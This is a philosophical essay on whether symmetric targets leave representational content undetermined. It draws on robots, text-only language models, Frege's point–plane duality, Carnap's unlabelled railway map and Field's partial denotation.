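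### When an asymmetry is too small to find

Exact symmetry is rare outside mathematics and designed experiments. In principle any asymmetry, however slight, is enough to exclude a rival, but measurements contain errors, and these can be larger than the asymmetry. The three shades show how this works. Let a and b be one person's judged distances from black to grey and from grey to white, and let a′ and b′ be the other person's. The distance from black to white contributes equally to both pairings, so the reversed pairing costs more than the true one by

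(a − b′)² + (b − a′)² − (a − a′)² − (b − b′)² = 2(a − b)(a′ − b′).

The true pairing beats the reversed one whenever this product is positive, meaning that grey is closer to the same end in both people's data. If the real distances are 0.9 and 1.1 and each judgement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about 86 per cent of the time. With an error of 0.5, it happens only 52 per cent of the time. Averaging 25 judgements of each distance reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1 and brings the figure back to 86 per cent. If grey were exactly midway, the figure would be 50 per cent however many judgements we averaged.

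Xu and Kanan found the same pattern in 93 sets of embeddings from various layers of 12 vision models. They split the units of each set in half and aligned the halves by their responses to the same nine colours, so the correct alignment was known. With the nine evenly spaced hues, 75 per cent of the alignments were catastrophically wrong, even though none of the 93 sets was exactly symmetric. The figure was 15 per cent with nine colours drawn at random from the whole colour solid, and 2 per cent with nine chosen to maximise the catastrophic cost.

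They also tried striped patterns at twelve evenly spaced orientations, where about half the alignments failed catastrophically. Shifting each orientation slightly made the set measurably less symmetric in 92 of the 93 cases, but the alignments were no more reliable, with 16 improving from catastrophic to acceptable and 12 going the other way. Only clearly uneven spacing helped much, reducing the failures from 52 to 19 per cent.

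## Can causes, use or training settle what structure leaves open?

Structural data cannot recover the labels of an exactly symmetric target, so a theory of content needs something else to fix them. The usual candidates are what causes a state, how a system uses it, and the training that shaped it, and the same test applies to all three.

Let F be all the facts that a theory of content uses, such as which relations hold, what makes each cell fire and which actions earned a reward. Let g be a symmetry of the target, and let g·F be the facts we get by replacing each target item a with g(a) and leaving the vehicles unchanged. Given F, the theory yields a set of supported assignments, T(F).

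1. The theory should have no favourites among the target items. If the facts change by g, its verdict should change by g too, so T(g·F) contains g∘f for every f in T(F).
2. Suppose that g changes none of the facts, so that g·F is the same as F.
3. Then T(g·F) is the same as T(F).
4. So if the theory supports f, it also supports g∘f.

An anchor can therefore exclude a rival only if the symmetry that produces that rival changes the anchor. The same argument showed the limits of the creature with symmetric colours, but here a theory of content takes the place of the creature's equivariant thinking.

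### Causes and correlations

A place cell that fires only in the north-west corner of the rat's box passes the test, because a quarter turn changes that fact into the claim that the cell fires only in the north-east corner, which is false. A cell that fires in every corner fails, because all eight symmetries of the box leave that fact unchanged. The wiring of an addition network links its points to tokens, but it fails as an anchor for numbers because multiplying all the numbers by the same residue leaves the training table unchanged.

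The link can be a correlation rather than a cause. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) imagines a cell in a frog's brain that responds to patches of light on the ground, where prey tends to land a moment later. Shea counts the cell as representing the prey's location, although the prey did not make it fire. If light on the left precedes prey on the left, exchanging left and right changes this correlation, so the correlation passes the test as well as a cause would.

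Not every cell needs its own link. Shea describes adding a place cell that does not respond to location but is connected to cells that do, and holds that these connections would give it a location to represent. In the same way, links for two adjacent cells in the bare box would settle what the other two represent.

### Successful use

Shea calls a structural correspondence exploitable if it meets two conditions. The system's processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and the matching relation in the world and the items it relates must matter to the system's tasks. The system exploits the correspondence when that correspondence directly helps explain success at those tasks. The first condition excludes relations such as slight differences in colour between neurons, which might match something in the world but have no effect on processing. The second excludes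 the asteroids that happen to match a frog's brain.

Neither condition distinguishes an assignment f from its rival g∘f, because both assignments involve the same relation among the vehicles, the same relation in the world and the same items. In Shea's account of the rat, the structural correspondence lets co-activation represent nearness, but each cell's correlation with a place determines which place it represents.

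Shea's reply to a better-known puzzle doesn't help here either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's brain represents flies or little black things, if all the little black things that frogs caught were flies. Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and that frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was black. This reply distinguishes two descriptions of the same objects, whereas mirror counterparts are different objects that fit the same description, and a causal explanation may apply equally to both.

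*Representation and unexploited content* objects to basing content on use at all, arguing that a representation can have content that its system cannot yet exploit. For example, a robot might carry a map of a maze before anyone has connected the map to its wheels, and the map plausibly already represents the layout. But structure alone can settle the layout. Without a connection to sensors, wheels or a maker's intentions, nothing determines which side of the map represents the left.

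### Training that rewards both sides equally

Training that rewards left and right equally can still anchor an internal state to one side. Suppose a robot earns rewards for 50 left turns and 50 right turns, and an internal state A was active during 48 of the left turns and 2 of the right ones. Exchanging left and right would keep both totals at 50 but make A active during 2 left turns and 48 right ones, which isn't what happened. The training history therefore ties A to the left. If A had been active during 25 turns of each kind, the exchange would change nothing, and the history wouldn't tie A to either side.

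Some states may have a history of the second kind. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* (2018) points out that the natural world has no systematic left–right bias, so an animal can benefit from treating mirror images as equivalent, although this habit makes it harder for children to tell b from d. If a state responds the same way whether a predator faces left or right, its history gives it no content about direction. The state doesn't seem to lack anything here, because the animal needs to run either way.

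### A robot with its map and motors reflected

A robot stands south of a square block, facing it. Its goal is directly behind the block, and passages lead round both sides. The robot's map is a list of four commands, A, B, B, A. Its motors turn left on A and right on B, so it turns left, right, right and left, which takes it round the west side.

We can reflect the map by swapping A and B in the list, and reflect the motors by swapping their wires, so that A turns the robot right and B turns it left. Suppose the robot makes each turn, left or right, correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a missed turn ends the run. It then completes four turns in 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of runs.

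| Robot | Turns | Success with both passages open | Success with the east passage closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | left, right, right, left | 81% | 81% |
| Map reflected | right, left, left, right | 81% | 0% |
| Motors reflected | right, left, left, right | 81% | 0% |
| Both reflected | left, right, right, left | 81% | 81% |

In the symmetric maze, all four robots have the same success rate, so it can't distinguish a content from its mirror image. Watching the wheels would show that A turns the original robot left, but if content has to help explain success, it isn't clear that this link counts. The robot would have done just as well if A had turned it right and B left, so in that maze it matters only that the two commands turn it opposite ways. If the east passage is closed, the direction matters, and a robot with only its map or only its motors reflected drives into the wrong side.

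If a robot's map and its response to commands are both reflected, it makes the same turns as the original in every maze, so no maze test can distinguish the two robots. Whether the content of its map has changed depends on which facts determine the content of a command.

If we go by what the commands now do, B means "turn left", so the list B, A, A, B still prescribes left, right, right, left, and the reflection has changed only the wiring. If we go strictly by past rewards, and someone made both changes after training, A still means "turn left". The map then prescribes the wrong route, but the robot still follows the correct one because its wires were exchanged too. This second reading becomes harder to defend as the altered robot earns rewards of its own, and it never arises for a robot built and trained with both reflections in place.

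People could in principle be in the same position. In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, Chalmers imagines fitting a newborn baby with devices that reverse left and right in all its senses and in its movements. Adults who put on reversing lenses misperceive things at first and adapt after some days, but Chalmers thinks the baby would not grow up with a lifelong illusion. On his view, an experience represents whatever normally causes it, so the kind of experience that represents "on the left" in other people would accurately represent "on the right" in this person.

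Chalmers supports this with an argument from scepticism. Evolution might have reversed the wiring in one of our ancestors. If such a reversal led to permanent error, we couldn't rule out that we are all wrong about which side is our left. Chalmers grants that the argument isn't conclusive, since there are other replies to scepticism. But if a reversal was present from the start, it is hard to name any fact that would make the content false, so the "only the wiring" verdict seems right.

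What the experiences would be like is a separate question. Cutter (2021), in *A puzzle about the experience of left and right*, argues that your mirror-inverted counterpart on a perfect mirror image of Earth would have the same experiences as you. Lee, in *The Experience of Left and Right*, reasons that if handedness is only a relation, you and your mirror twin would have opposite experiences when looking at the same scene. You might both still represent the scene correctly.

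Lee also shows that successful steering doesn't prove a system can say which side an object is on. His Simple Simon has a perfectly symmetric brain and, like Huggett's symmetric person, can't say this, yet he reaches towards the correct side. We could build a similar robot with a light sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. It would turn towards any lamp, and each sensor would have an anchor on its own side, but the robot would have no state that could prompt the word "left" for one side and "right" for the other.

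### Left and right in a model trained only on text

A language model trained only on text has no body to connect the words "left" and "right" to particular sides, and the two words seem to be used in mirror-image ways. If swapping them throughout the training text made no difference to how words occur together, the text could not determine which side either word refers to.

The exchange does make a difference. "Most people write with their right hand" would become "Most people write with their left hand", which people seldom say. We could try to repair this with a larger exchange, as defenders of Locke did with colours, and swap "most" and "few" as well. But then "Most people have two eyes" would become "Few people have two eyes", and repairing that would disturb still more sentences.

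As with "May" and "march", some differences between the two words are irrelevant, such as the fact that "right" also means "correct". The writing hand does concern the sides, and it gives the model a description of the right as the side of the hand that most people write with. Gardner's distant listener could learn this sentence without finding out which way to turn, having never seen a person. The description would still apply to only one side. (The text presumably also describes the cobalt experiment, which would serve even a listener who had never heard of people.)

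All this assumes that the model's words for people, hands and writing refer to things outside the text. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a reason to doubt that. They imagined two castaways on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages, and a super-intelligent octopus that taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts sending its own replies. The octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, so intuitively it doesn't represent coconuts.

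Williams takes the doubt seriously but thinks that a text-only model could represent the world if it exploited a structural correspondence with it. But the model might instead exploit a correspondence only with the statistics of words. Because those statistics partly match the world, the model's states would match it too, but this match would be a side effect and would not help explain the model's success.

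The two readings imply different standards of success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard and went on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting the next word. Williams uses the training history to decide which task a model has. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards probable words whether or not they are true. Later training on people's ratings can reward an answer because it is true.

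Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that training on ratings can connect a model's internal states with the world, and argue that pre-training alone can do so in limited domains. Williams also accepts that a model might represent real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write. The statistical reading is therefore most plausible for models that have only been pre-trained, and even for them it needs evidence about how the model works.

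The mirror problem of which side "right" stands for is easier than the problem of whether it stands for a side at all. In either case, "left" and "right" have different roles, because most people write with their right hand, and this difference appears both in the world and in the statistics of words. The asymmetry settles which side "right" stands for if it stands for one, but can't show that it does.

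Williams proposes choosing between the readings by adjusting a model's internal activity to match either the world or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. This test works only if the two structures differ. They probably do for capitals, since people mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

In a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activity for a city towards or away from the pattern implied by its true coordinates. Shifting it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country. But the experiment did not test the rival correspondence with word statistics, and it scored answers by whether they were geographically correct, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

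Williams's method can't distinguish an assignment from its mirror image, because the two fit equally well after any adjustment. To test which side "right" stands for, an experimenter would have to change something that swapping left and right does not preserve, such as the model's association between "right" and the writing hand.

### Is an anchor one more thing to interpret?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised an objection that would count against any anchor. If a theorist says that a state represents whatever causes it, Putnam would reply that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that the word "causes" needs an interpretation as much as any other word.

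We can make the objection exact for left and right by saying that an item "causes*" a state when the item's mirror counterpart causes it. If the left lamp causes state A, then the right lamp causes* A. So if "causes" means causes*, the theorist's sentence is true on the mirrored assignment, where A stands for the right lamp.

The standard reply is that the causal relation has to hold, but nobody has to represent it. Light from the left lamp reaches the left sensor whether or not anyone has a word for causing. Putnam's defenders answer that he never expected a sentence about causation to fix reference, but wanted a substantive and plausible account of the causation that is supposed to fix it. That is a fair demand on a general theory of reference, but the reply seems sufficient for the two lamps, because reinterpreting "causes" doesn't redirect any light.

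A causal link can fix what a term refers to even where a description fails. Suppose the universe also contains a perfect mirror image of Earth. "The side of most people's writing hand" then no longer picks out a side, because half of all people are mirror-inverted. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox*, allows the descriptions that introduce a term to mention the speaker's situation, as "this planet" does, and to involve causal acquaintance. "The side of most people's writing hand on this planet" does pick out a side, because each speaker has causal links with only one of the two planets.

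This universe is symmetric as a whole, but the anchors still fix the assignment because the symmetry moves the speakers along with their surroundings. If item a causes state v on Earth, then the mirror item a′ causes the mirror state v′ on the other planet. The reflection carries the pair (v, a) to the pair (v′, a′), which already belongs to the same assignment, so the symmetry produces no rival assignment.

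The anchors fail when the reflection moves the items but leaves the vehicle where it is. Suppose a symmetric robot stands on the plane that divides a symmetric world, with a lamp on each side and a single sensor in the middle. Whenever the left lamp affects the sensor, the right lamp affects it in the same way. If the past was symmetric too, every success and every reward involving the sensor has a mirror image involving the same sensor. The causal relation is real, but it links the sensor to both lamps equally, so it can't make the sensor stand for only one of them. Our world is not symmetric in this way, and even if it had started out symmetric, it would not stay symmetric because of parity violation.

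## If nothing settles it, was there ever a fact about which target was meant?

A sensor midway between two lamps, in a world that has always been symmetric, has the same causal links with both. Perhaps its state stands for one of the lamps and nobody can ever find out which. Or perhaps there is nothing to find out. Let f be one assignment and g the symmetry that turns it into a rival. The argument for "no fact" then runs as follows:

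1. What a state stands for depends only on structure, causes and use, including past use and training.
2. The symmetry g changes none of these facts.
3. So whatever supports f supports g∘f equally well.
4. So nothing makes f correct rather than g∘f.
5. An assignment can't be the one correct assignment if nothing makes it so.
6. So neither f nor g∘f is the one correct assignment.

Step 3 follows from the first two by the invariance test, which bars a theory of content from favouring any of the target items. Putnam's permutation argument reaches a similar conclusion about reference in general, but it reinterprets the relations along with the objects. This argument keeps the meaning of the relations fixed, so it applies only to symmetric targets.

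Step 1 is false if experience contributes something to content that structure, causes and use do not. Breckenridge and Magidor reject step 5 because they hold that "i" refers to one particular root of −1, although no fact about its use determines which.

Step 2 concerns all the relevant facts, including those we don't know. The person who found the strip with five dots has evidence that fits both directions, but the surveyor's intention fits only one. It can also be unclear which facts are relevant. The researchers who trained the addition network decided that slot 5 was the number 5. If the network's states get their content from the people who read them, as the strip does from the surveyor, step 2 is false and the point for slot 5 stands for 5. If their content has to come from the network's own training and use, 112 namings fit the addition table equally well. Both answers may be right,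 the first about what the point means to the researchers and the second about what it means within the network.

Even if every step holds, the sensor's state may still have some content. It could represent that at least one lamp is lit without representing which one.

### Geometry with points and planes exchanged

In 1884, Gottlob Frege imagined two rational beings who share only this weaker kind of content. They can picture only projective relations, such as three points lying on one line or four points in one plane. What one pictures as a point, the other pictures as a plane, and vice versa, so when one pictures the line that joins two points, the other pictures the line where two planes meet.

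Projective geometry adds points at infinity to ordinary space, so that parallel lines and parallel planes meet there. Exchanging the words "point" and "plane" in any theorem then gives another theorem. Any two points lie on exactly one common line, and any two planes meet in exactly one line. Three points not on one line lie in exactly one common plane, and three planes with no line in common meet in exactly one point.

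Coordinates show why this works. We can describe a point by four numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, not all zero, of which only the ratios matter, and a plane by four numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ in the same way. The point lies in the plane exactly when

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ = 0.

Exchanging the two lists of numbers leaves the equation unchanged. Swapping each point with the plane that has the same four numbers therefore preserves the relation between a point and a plane that contains it. This swap is an automorphism, provided that "is a point" is not on the list of relations.

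Frege concluded that the two beings could talk to each other without ever noticing the difference. They would agree on every theorem, and he thought that even a disagreement about which figures were beautiful would not reliably reveal it. The word "point" has an objective meaning for both of them, but that meaning can't include what either one pictures. Kleiner similarly holds that, for labels for experiences, only an equivalence class has a shared meaning.

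Frege did not deny that each being has its own mental pictures. His example supports the view that a shared word has only orbit-level content, but it leaves open whether there is a further fact about what each being privately pictures.

The example also shows a difficulty with assigning orbit-level content to one word at a time. Every truth about points alone has a matching truth about planes, so "point" and "plane" would come out as synonyms. But they aren't synonyms, because replacing "plane" with "point" can make a true sentence false. "Every point lies in some plane" is true, while "every point lies in some point" is false, since this relation holds only between a point and a plane. Orbit-level content therefore has to belong to the two words together, just as it belonged to pairs of cells on the compass.

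Someone who thinks the beings' words never had more than orbit-level content should reconsider if the beings turn out to use a relation that exchanging points and planes does not preserve. In ordinary geometry, which has no points at infinity, parallelism is such a relation, because two parallel planes share no line, while any two points lie on a common line. A being that could recognise parallel planes could tell points from planes, so each word would have its own content.

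### Stations without names

In 1934 Hermann Weyl made a claim about science as a whole that resembles Frege's. He held that a science can determine its subject matter only up to isomorphism, and that the "nature" of its objects is completely irrelevant to it. *Weyl on mathematics vs. reality* (Rudnyi, 2012) quotes the claim from a book by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thinks it rests partly on the conviction that scientific representation is mathematical. Anyone who thinks scientists can also fix a subject matter by pointing to a sample has a reason to resist Weyl's claim.

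The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analogy Weyl used to illustrate his general outlook. Objects are like points on a plane, subjects are like coordinate systems, and the way an object appears to a subject is like the coordinates of a point. He had barycentric coordinates in mind, which are the weights to place at the corners of a triangle so that it balances at the point. Equal weights pick out the centre of the triangle, so people who use different triangles will use the same numbers for different points.

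In the analogy, the point exists and each subject describes it differently. Weyl also called isomorphism a barrier to knowledge, which suggests that objects have a nature that science doesn't reach. His claim by itself therefore supports underdetermination, not indeterminacy.

Carnap drew a stronger conclusion in 1928. He imagined a map of the Eurasian railways that shows every station as a dot and every connection as a line, but has no names and distorts the distances. To work out which dot is which station, we can compare the map with the real network:

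1. Find the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose that there are twenty, with eight lines each.
2. Count the stations along each line to the next junction. Two junctions will hardly ever share all eight counts.
3. If two do, compare their neighbouring junctions in the same way, then the neighbours of those, and so on.
4. Once one dot has a name, the rest are easy, because few names are possible for the dots next to it.

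If two stations still match after we have searched the whole rail network, Carnap would add a map of the roads, then one of the telephone lines, then relations of climate, trade and history. These maps must also be unlabelled, so that the description stays purely structural. If two places match in every relation known to any science, he concludes, they are indistinguishable for science. A man in one of them can't distinguish it by insisting that he is here and not there, because a man just like him is saying the same in the other.

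Carnap adds that two such places would be strictly identical, not just alike. He calls this claim apparently paradoxical and doesn't defend it at that point. The claim seems too strong. In a world that contained only five stations along a line, the two end stations would match, and so would the second and the fourth. If matching stations were identical, the line would have only three stations.

The case of the two men doesn't show that reference fails either. Unlike the sensor between the lamps, each man changes places along with his surroundings, so his "here" still refers to his own station, as people's words did on the two mirror-image Earths. But we lack a description from which an outsider could tell which station we mean.

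### What acquaintance could add

Carnap dismissed the difference between being here and being there as subjective. Those who believe in a hidden fact think some subjective differences are real, and that experience is the best place to look for them.

Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, asks how much a mathematical description of experience can capture. In his simplified model, each place in the visual field has two coordinates, and each colour has three, which give its position on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. All five coordinates run from −1 to 1, and a person's whole visual experience is a function that gives each place a colour.

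How precisely the function picks out its target depends on what we are allowed to say about the axes. If we say only that they are dimensions of experience, the function might just as well describe sounds spread over a two-dimensional field. If we say that three of them are colour dimensions, it still doesn't distinguish red from blue. The triple (1, 0, 1) is pure red if the coordinates measure redness, blueness and brightness in that order, but pure blue if the first two are swapped. Saying which axis measures redness removes the ambiguity, but Chalmers doubts that the description would still be structural. He thinks the same may be true of left and right in the visual field.

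He supports this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. We could tell Mary every structural fact about what people experience when they look at roses, and she still wouldn't know what the experience is like. A description that includes redness is not structural, and she couldn't fully grasp it in her room. On Chalmers's reading, Carnap would have rejected both Mary's missing knowledge and swapped colours as meaningless.

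Acquaintance can exclude a rival assignment only if it is acquaintance with an item. Kleiner reports that Lyre, following Russell, answers Newman's problem by saying that we are directly acquainted with some relations in space and time, because our sense organs encode them. This acquaintance may determine which relations we are talking about, but an automorphism preserves those relations, so every rival assignment remains. The philosophers William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup take Newman's problem to show that consciousness has intrinsic qualities. If they are right, an experience of red has a quality apart from its relations, but it would not follow that red and blue could trade places.

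We may be unable to ask about a fact that every relation leaves out. Dasgupta argued in 2015 that some ignorance is inexpressible. If space exists independently of the things in it, the whole universe could have been a metre away from where it is. Then there is something we don't know about our position, but we can't say what it is. If we ask "Are we here?", the answer is trivially yes, and every landmark we could mention would have moved with us. The twins with swapped colours are in a similar situation. Each can say "blood looks like this to me" and be right, but neither can say how the other might differ.

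Elsewhere Dasgupta treats undetectability as a reason to give up such facts. In *Identifying Primitive Individuals*, Wörner (2024) considers Dasgupta's argument that individuals are not among the basic constituents of the world. If they were, their detectable qualities could not fully account for them, and it would be unclear how anyone could identify them. Dasgupta rejects basic individuals on the basis of this worry and a lesson from the history of physics, while Wörner defends them. So philosophers still disagree about whether undetectability is enough to reject a fact.

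The main objection to a hidden fact about colour is that it would explain nothing anyone does. It would not even explain why people say they are directly aware of how red looks, since a twin with swapped colours would say so too, for the same physical reasons. A realist can answer that the evidence is the experience itself, not the report. This is hard to refute, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

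Because both sides predict the same behaviour, no behavioural experiment could persuade the realist. The realist might instead be persuaded by an explanation of why people would be convinced that they were acquainted with such qualities even if the qualities didn't exist. If it accounted for every detail of the conviction, the conviction would no longer be good evidence that the qualities exist. A sceptic should take the realist more seriously if every such explanation turned out to assume the qualities it was meant to explain away.

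This view has much less in its favour for targets outside experience. Chalmers notes that qualities like redness are plausibly knowable, unlike the hidden natures that some philosophers attribute to physical things. Hardly anyone claims to be acquainted with i as opposed to −i, and we have no evidence that an addition network is acquainted with the number 5. Chalmers also accepts that structural notions are enough for a central part of the science of colour experience.

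### Several candidates at once

In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed that a word can partially denote each of several candidates when nothing settles which one was meant. His example was Newton's word "mass". Relativity distinguishes rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which grows with an object's speed. Newton's use of the word fits each in some respects, and on Field's view nothing makes either one what he meant, so the word partially denotes both. A sentence is true if it is true on every candidate, false if it is false on every candidate, and otherwise neither. "An object's mass is the same for every observer" is therefore neither true nor false in Newton's language, because it holds only for rest mass.

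We can apply this rule to the compass with the relations "adjacent" and "opposite". Number the cells 1 to 4 in order around the ring. Eight assignments fit, and each sentence is true on some number of them. (An "if" sentence here counts as true whenever its first half is false.)

| Sentence | Assignments on which it is true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 and 3 stand for opposite points | 8 | true |
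| Cells 1 and 2 stand for opposite points | 0 | false |
| Cell 1 stands for north | 2 | neither |
| Cell 1 stands for north, east, south or west | 8 | true |
| If cell 1 stands for north, cell 3 stands for south | 8 | true |
| If cell 1 stands for north, cell 2 stands for east | 7 | neither |

Ordinary reasoning remains safe, because if the premises of a valid argument are true on all eight assignments, so is its conclusion. Oddly, "north, east, south or west" is true although none of the four alternatives is true.

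The candidates have to be whole assignments. If each cell partially denoted the four points independently of the others, cells 1 and 3 would have 16 combinations of points between them. Only four of those are opposite pairs, so the first sentence in the table would no longer be true.

The phrase "stands for" also causes a problem. On each of the eight assignments, cell 1 stands for exactly one point, so "Cell 1 stands for exactly one point" is true by Field's rule, even though the proposal was that no single point is the right one. A defender can answer that "stands for" in that sentence is a different relation from partial denotation, which we use to describe the situation from outside. This answer is consistent, but it means the sentence can't express the indeterminacy that the theory is about.

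Partial denotation and the orbit-level view agree that cells 1 and 3 stand for opposite points and that cells 1 and 2 don't. They differ over "cell 1 stands for north". On the orbit-level view, that sentence is false, as are the matching sentences about east, south and west, and so is "cell 1 stands for north, east, south or west". On Field's rule for partial denotation, the four separate sentences are neither true nor false, but the "or" sentence is true.

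The two views also describe a later anchor differently. Suppose that cell 1 acquires a causal link to north and cell 2 a link to east. On Field's approach, these links select one of eight candidates that the map already had. On the orbit-level view, they give the map content it lacked. The animal behaves the same way on both descriptions, so the choice between them seems mostly a matter of convenience. Field's approach has the advantage that, within each assignment, we can still build the content of the whole map from the contents of its cells. Someone who prefers it should give it up if one candidate turns out to be better supported than the others, or if they can't accept that an "or" sentence can be true when none of its alternatives is.

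### What a map can still get wrong

On either description, the map still has enough content to be mistaken. It can represent that two directions are opposite, that two are adjacent, or that a direction is the same as before. If the activity moves from cell 1 to cell 3 while the animal makes only a quarter turn, the map represents a half turn, which is wrong on all eight assignments. Similarly, the sensor's state is mistaken if it signals a lit lamp when both lamps are off.

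A map with only orbit-level content doesn't represent anything as left or as north, so it can't be wrong about which way is north. This matters little to an animal that only needs to return the way it came, because it can compare its present state with a remembered one.

The ambiguity matters more when two systems have to coordinate. Suppose two robots have separate maps of the same symmetric corridor, with no anchors, and one tells the other, "wait at the end that my cell 1 stands for". The message doesn't determine which end. If each robot picks an end at random, they will meet half the time.

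### An asymmetry far away

Some people will consider this problem purely theoretical, because real brains, bodies and surroundings are never perfectly symmetric. On their view, step 2 of the argument is always false in practice, and a careful enough search will find a fact that favours one assignment.

Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, suggests that if we had a map of the structure of someone's experience, a few bits of information from a report might be enough to locate what they are experiencing. He compares this to a hiker who finds their position on a map from the angles between three landmarks. But the hiker has to know which landmark is which. On a symmetric map with no names, the same angles would also fit the mirror-image position.

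As the addition networks showed, an asymmetry in the vehicle doesn't help determine which target is meant unless the target has a matching one. For targets like the complex numbers or the sums modulo 113, the only facts left to appeal to are which labels people have chosen.

Physical targets do have asymmetries, but an asymmetry may distinguish two rival targets without giving us a reason to choose either. Suppose there is a mountain a hundred kilometres east of the sensor and its two lamps. The world is no longer symmetric, since one lamp is nearer the mountain, and the invariance test no longer rules out a theory that picks that lamp as the target. But we have no reason to pick it, because the sensor responds to the two lamps exactly as before. If someone removed the mountain, nothing that the robot detects, does or achieves would change. A content that depended on the mountain would be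 part of how we describe the robot and would explain nothing about the robot itself.

An asymmetry can be close by and still be irrelevant. The robot discussed earlier earned rewards for 50 left turns and 50 right turns. If one of its internal states was active during 50 of those 100 turns, chosen at random, the chance that exactly 25 of those 50 were left turns is about 16 per cent. In the other 84 per cent of cases, exchanging left and right would change the state's history. If any imbalance were enough to fix content, most states that had nothing to do with direction would stand for a side.

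A more reasonable requirement is that the system responds to the asymmetry and would do worse without it. People who used the word "left" in 1900 met this requirement because their lopsided bodies and shared surroundings let them follow one another's directions. Weak decays were already asymmetric, but nobody's use of the word depended on them. Feynman's distant listener does depend on them, using the decay of cobalt to work out which side the heart goes on.

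The requirement also implies what evidence should change each side's view. Anyone who thinks asymmetry always settles content should reconsider if engineers build a device whose performance does not depend on any fact that distinguishes the rivals. The robot in the symmetric maze comes close, since it succeeds equally often whichever way its commands turn it. Anyone who thinks the robot's commands have no content about left and right should reconsider if someone closes the east passage and the robot learns from its failures. Its success then depends on which way a command turns it, and the command may come to mean "left" even if it had no such meaning before.
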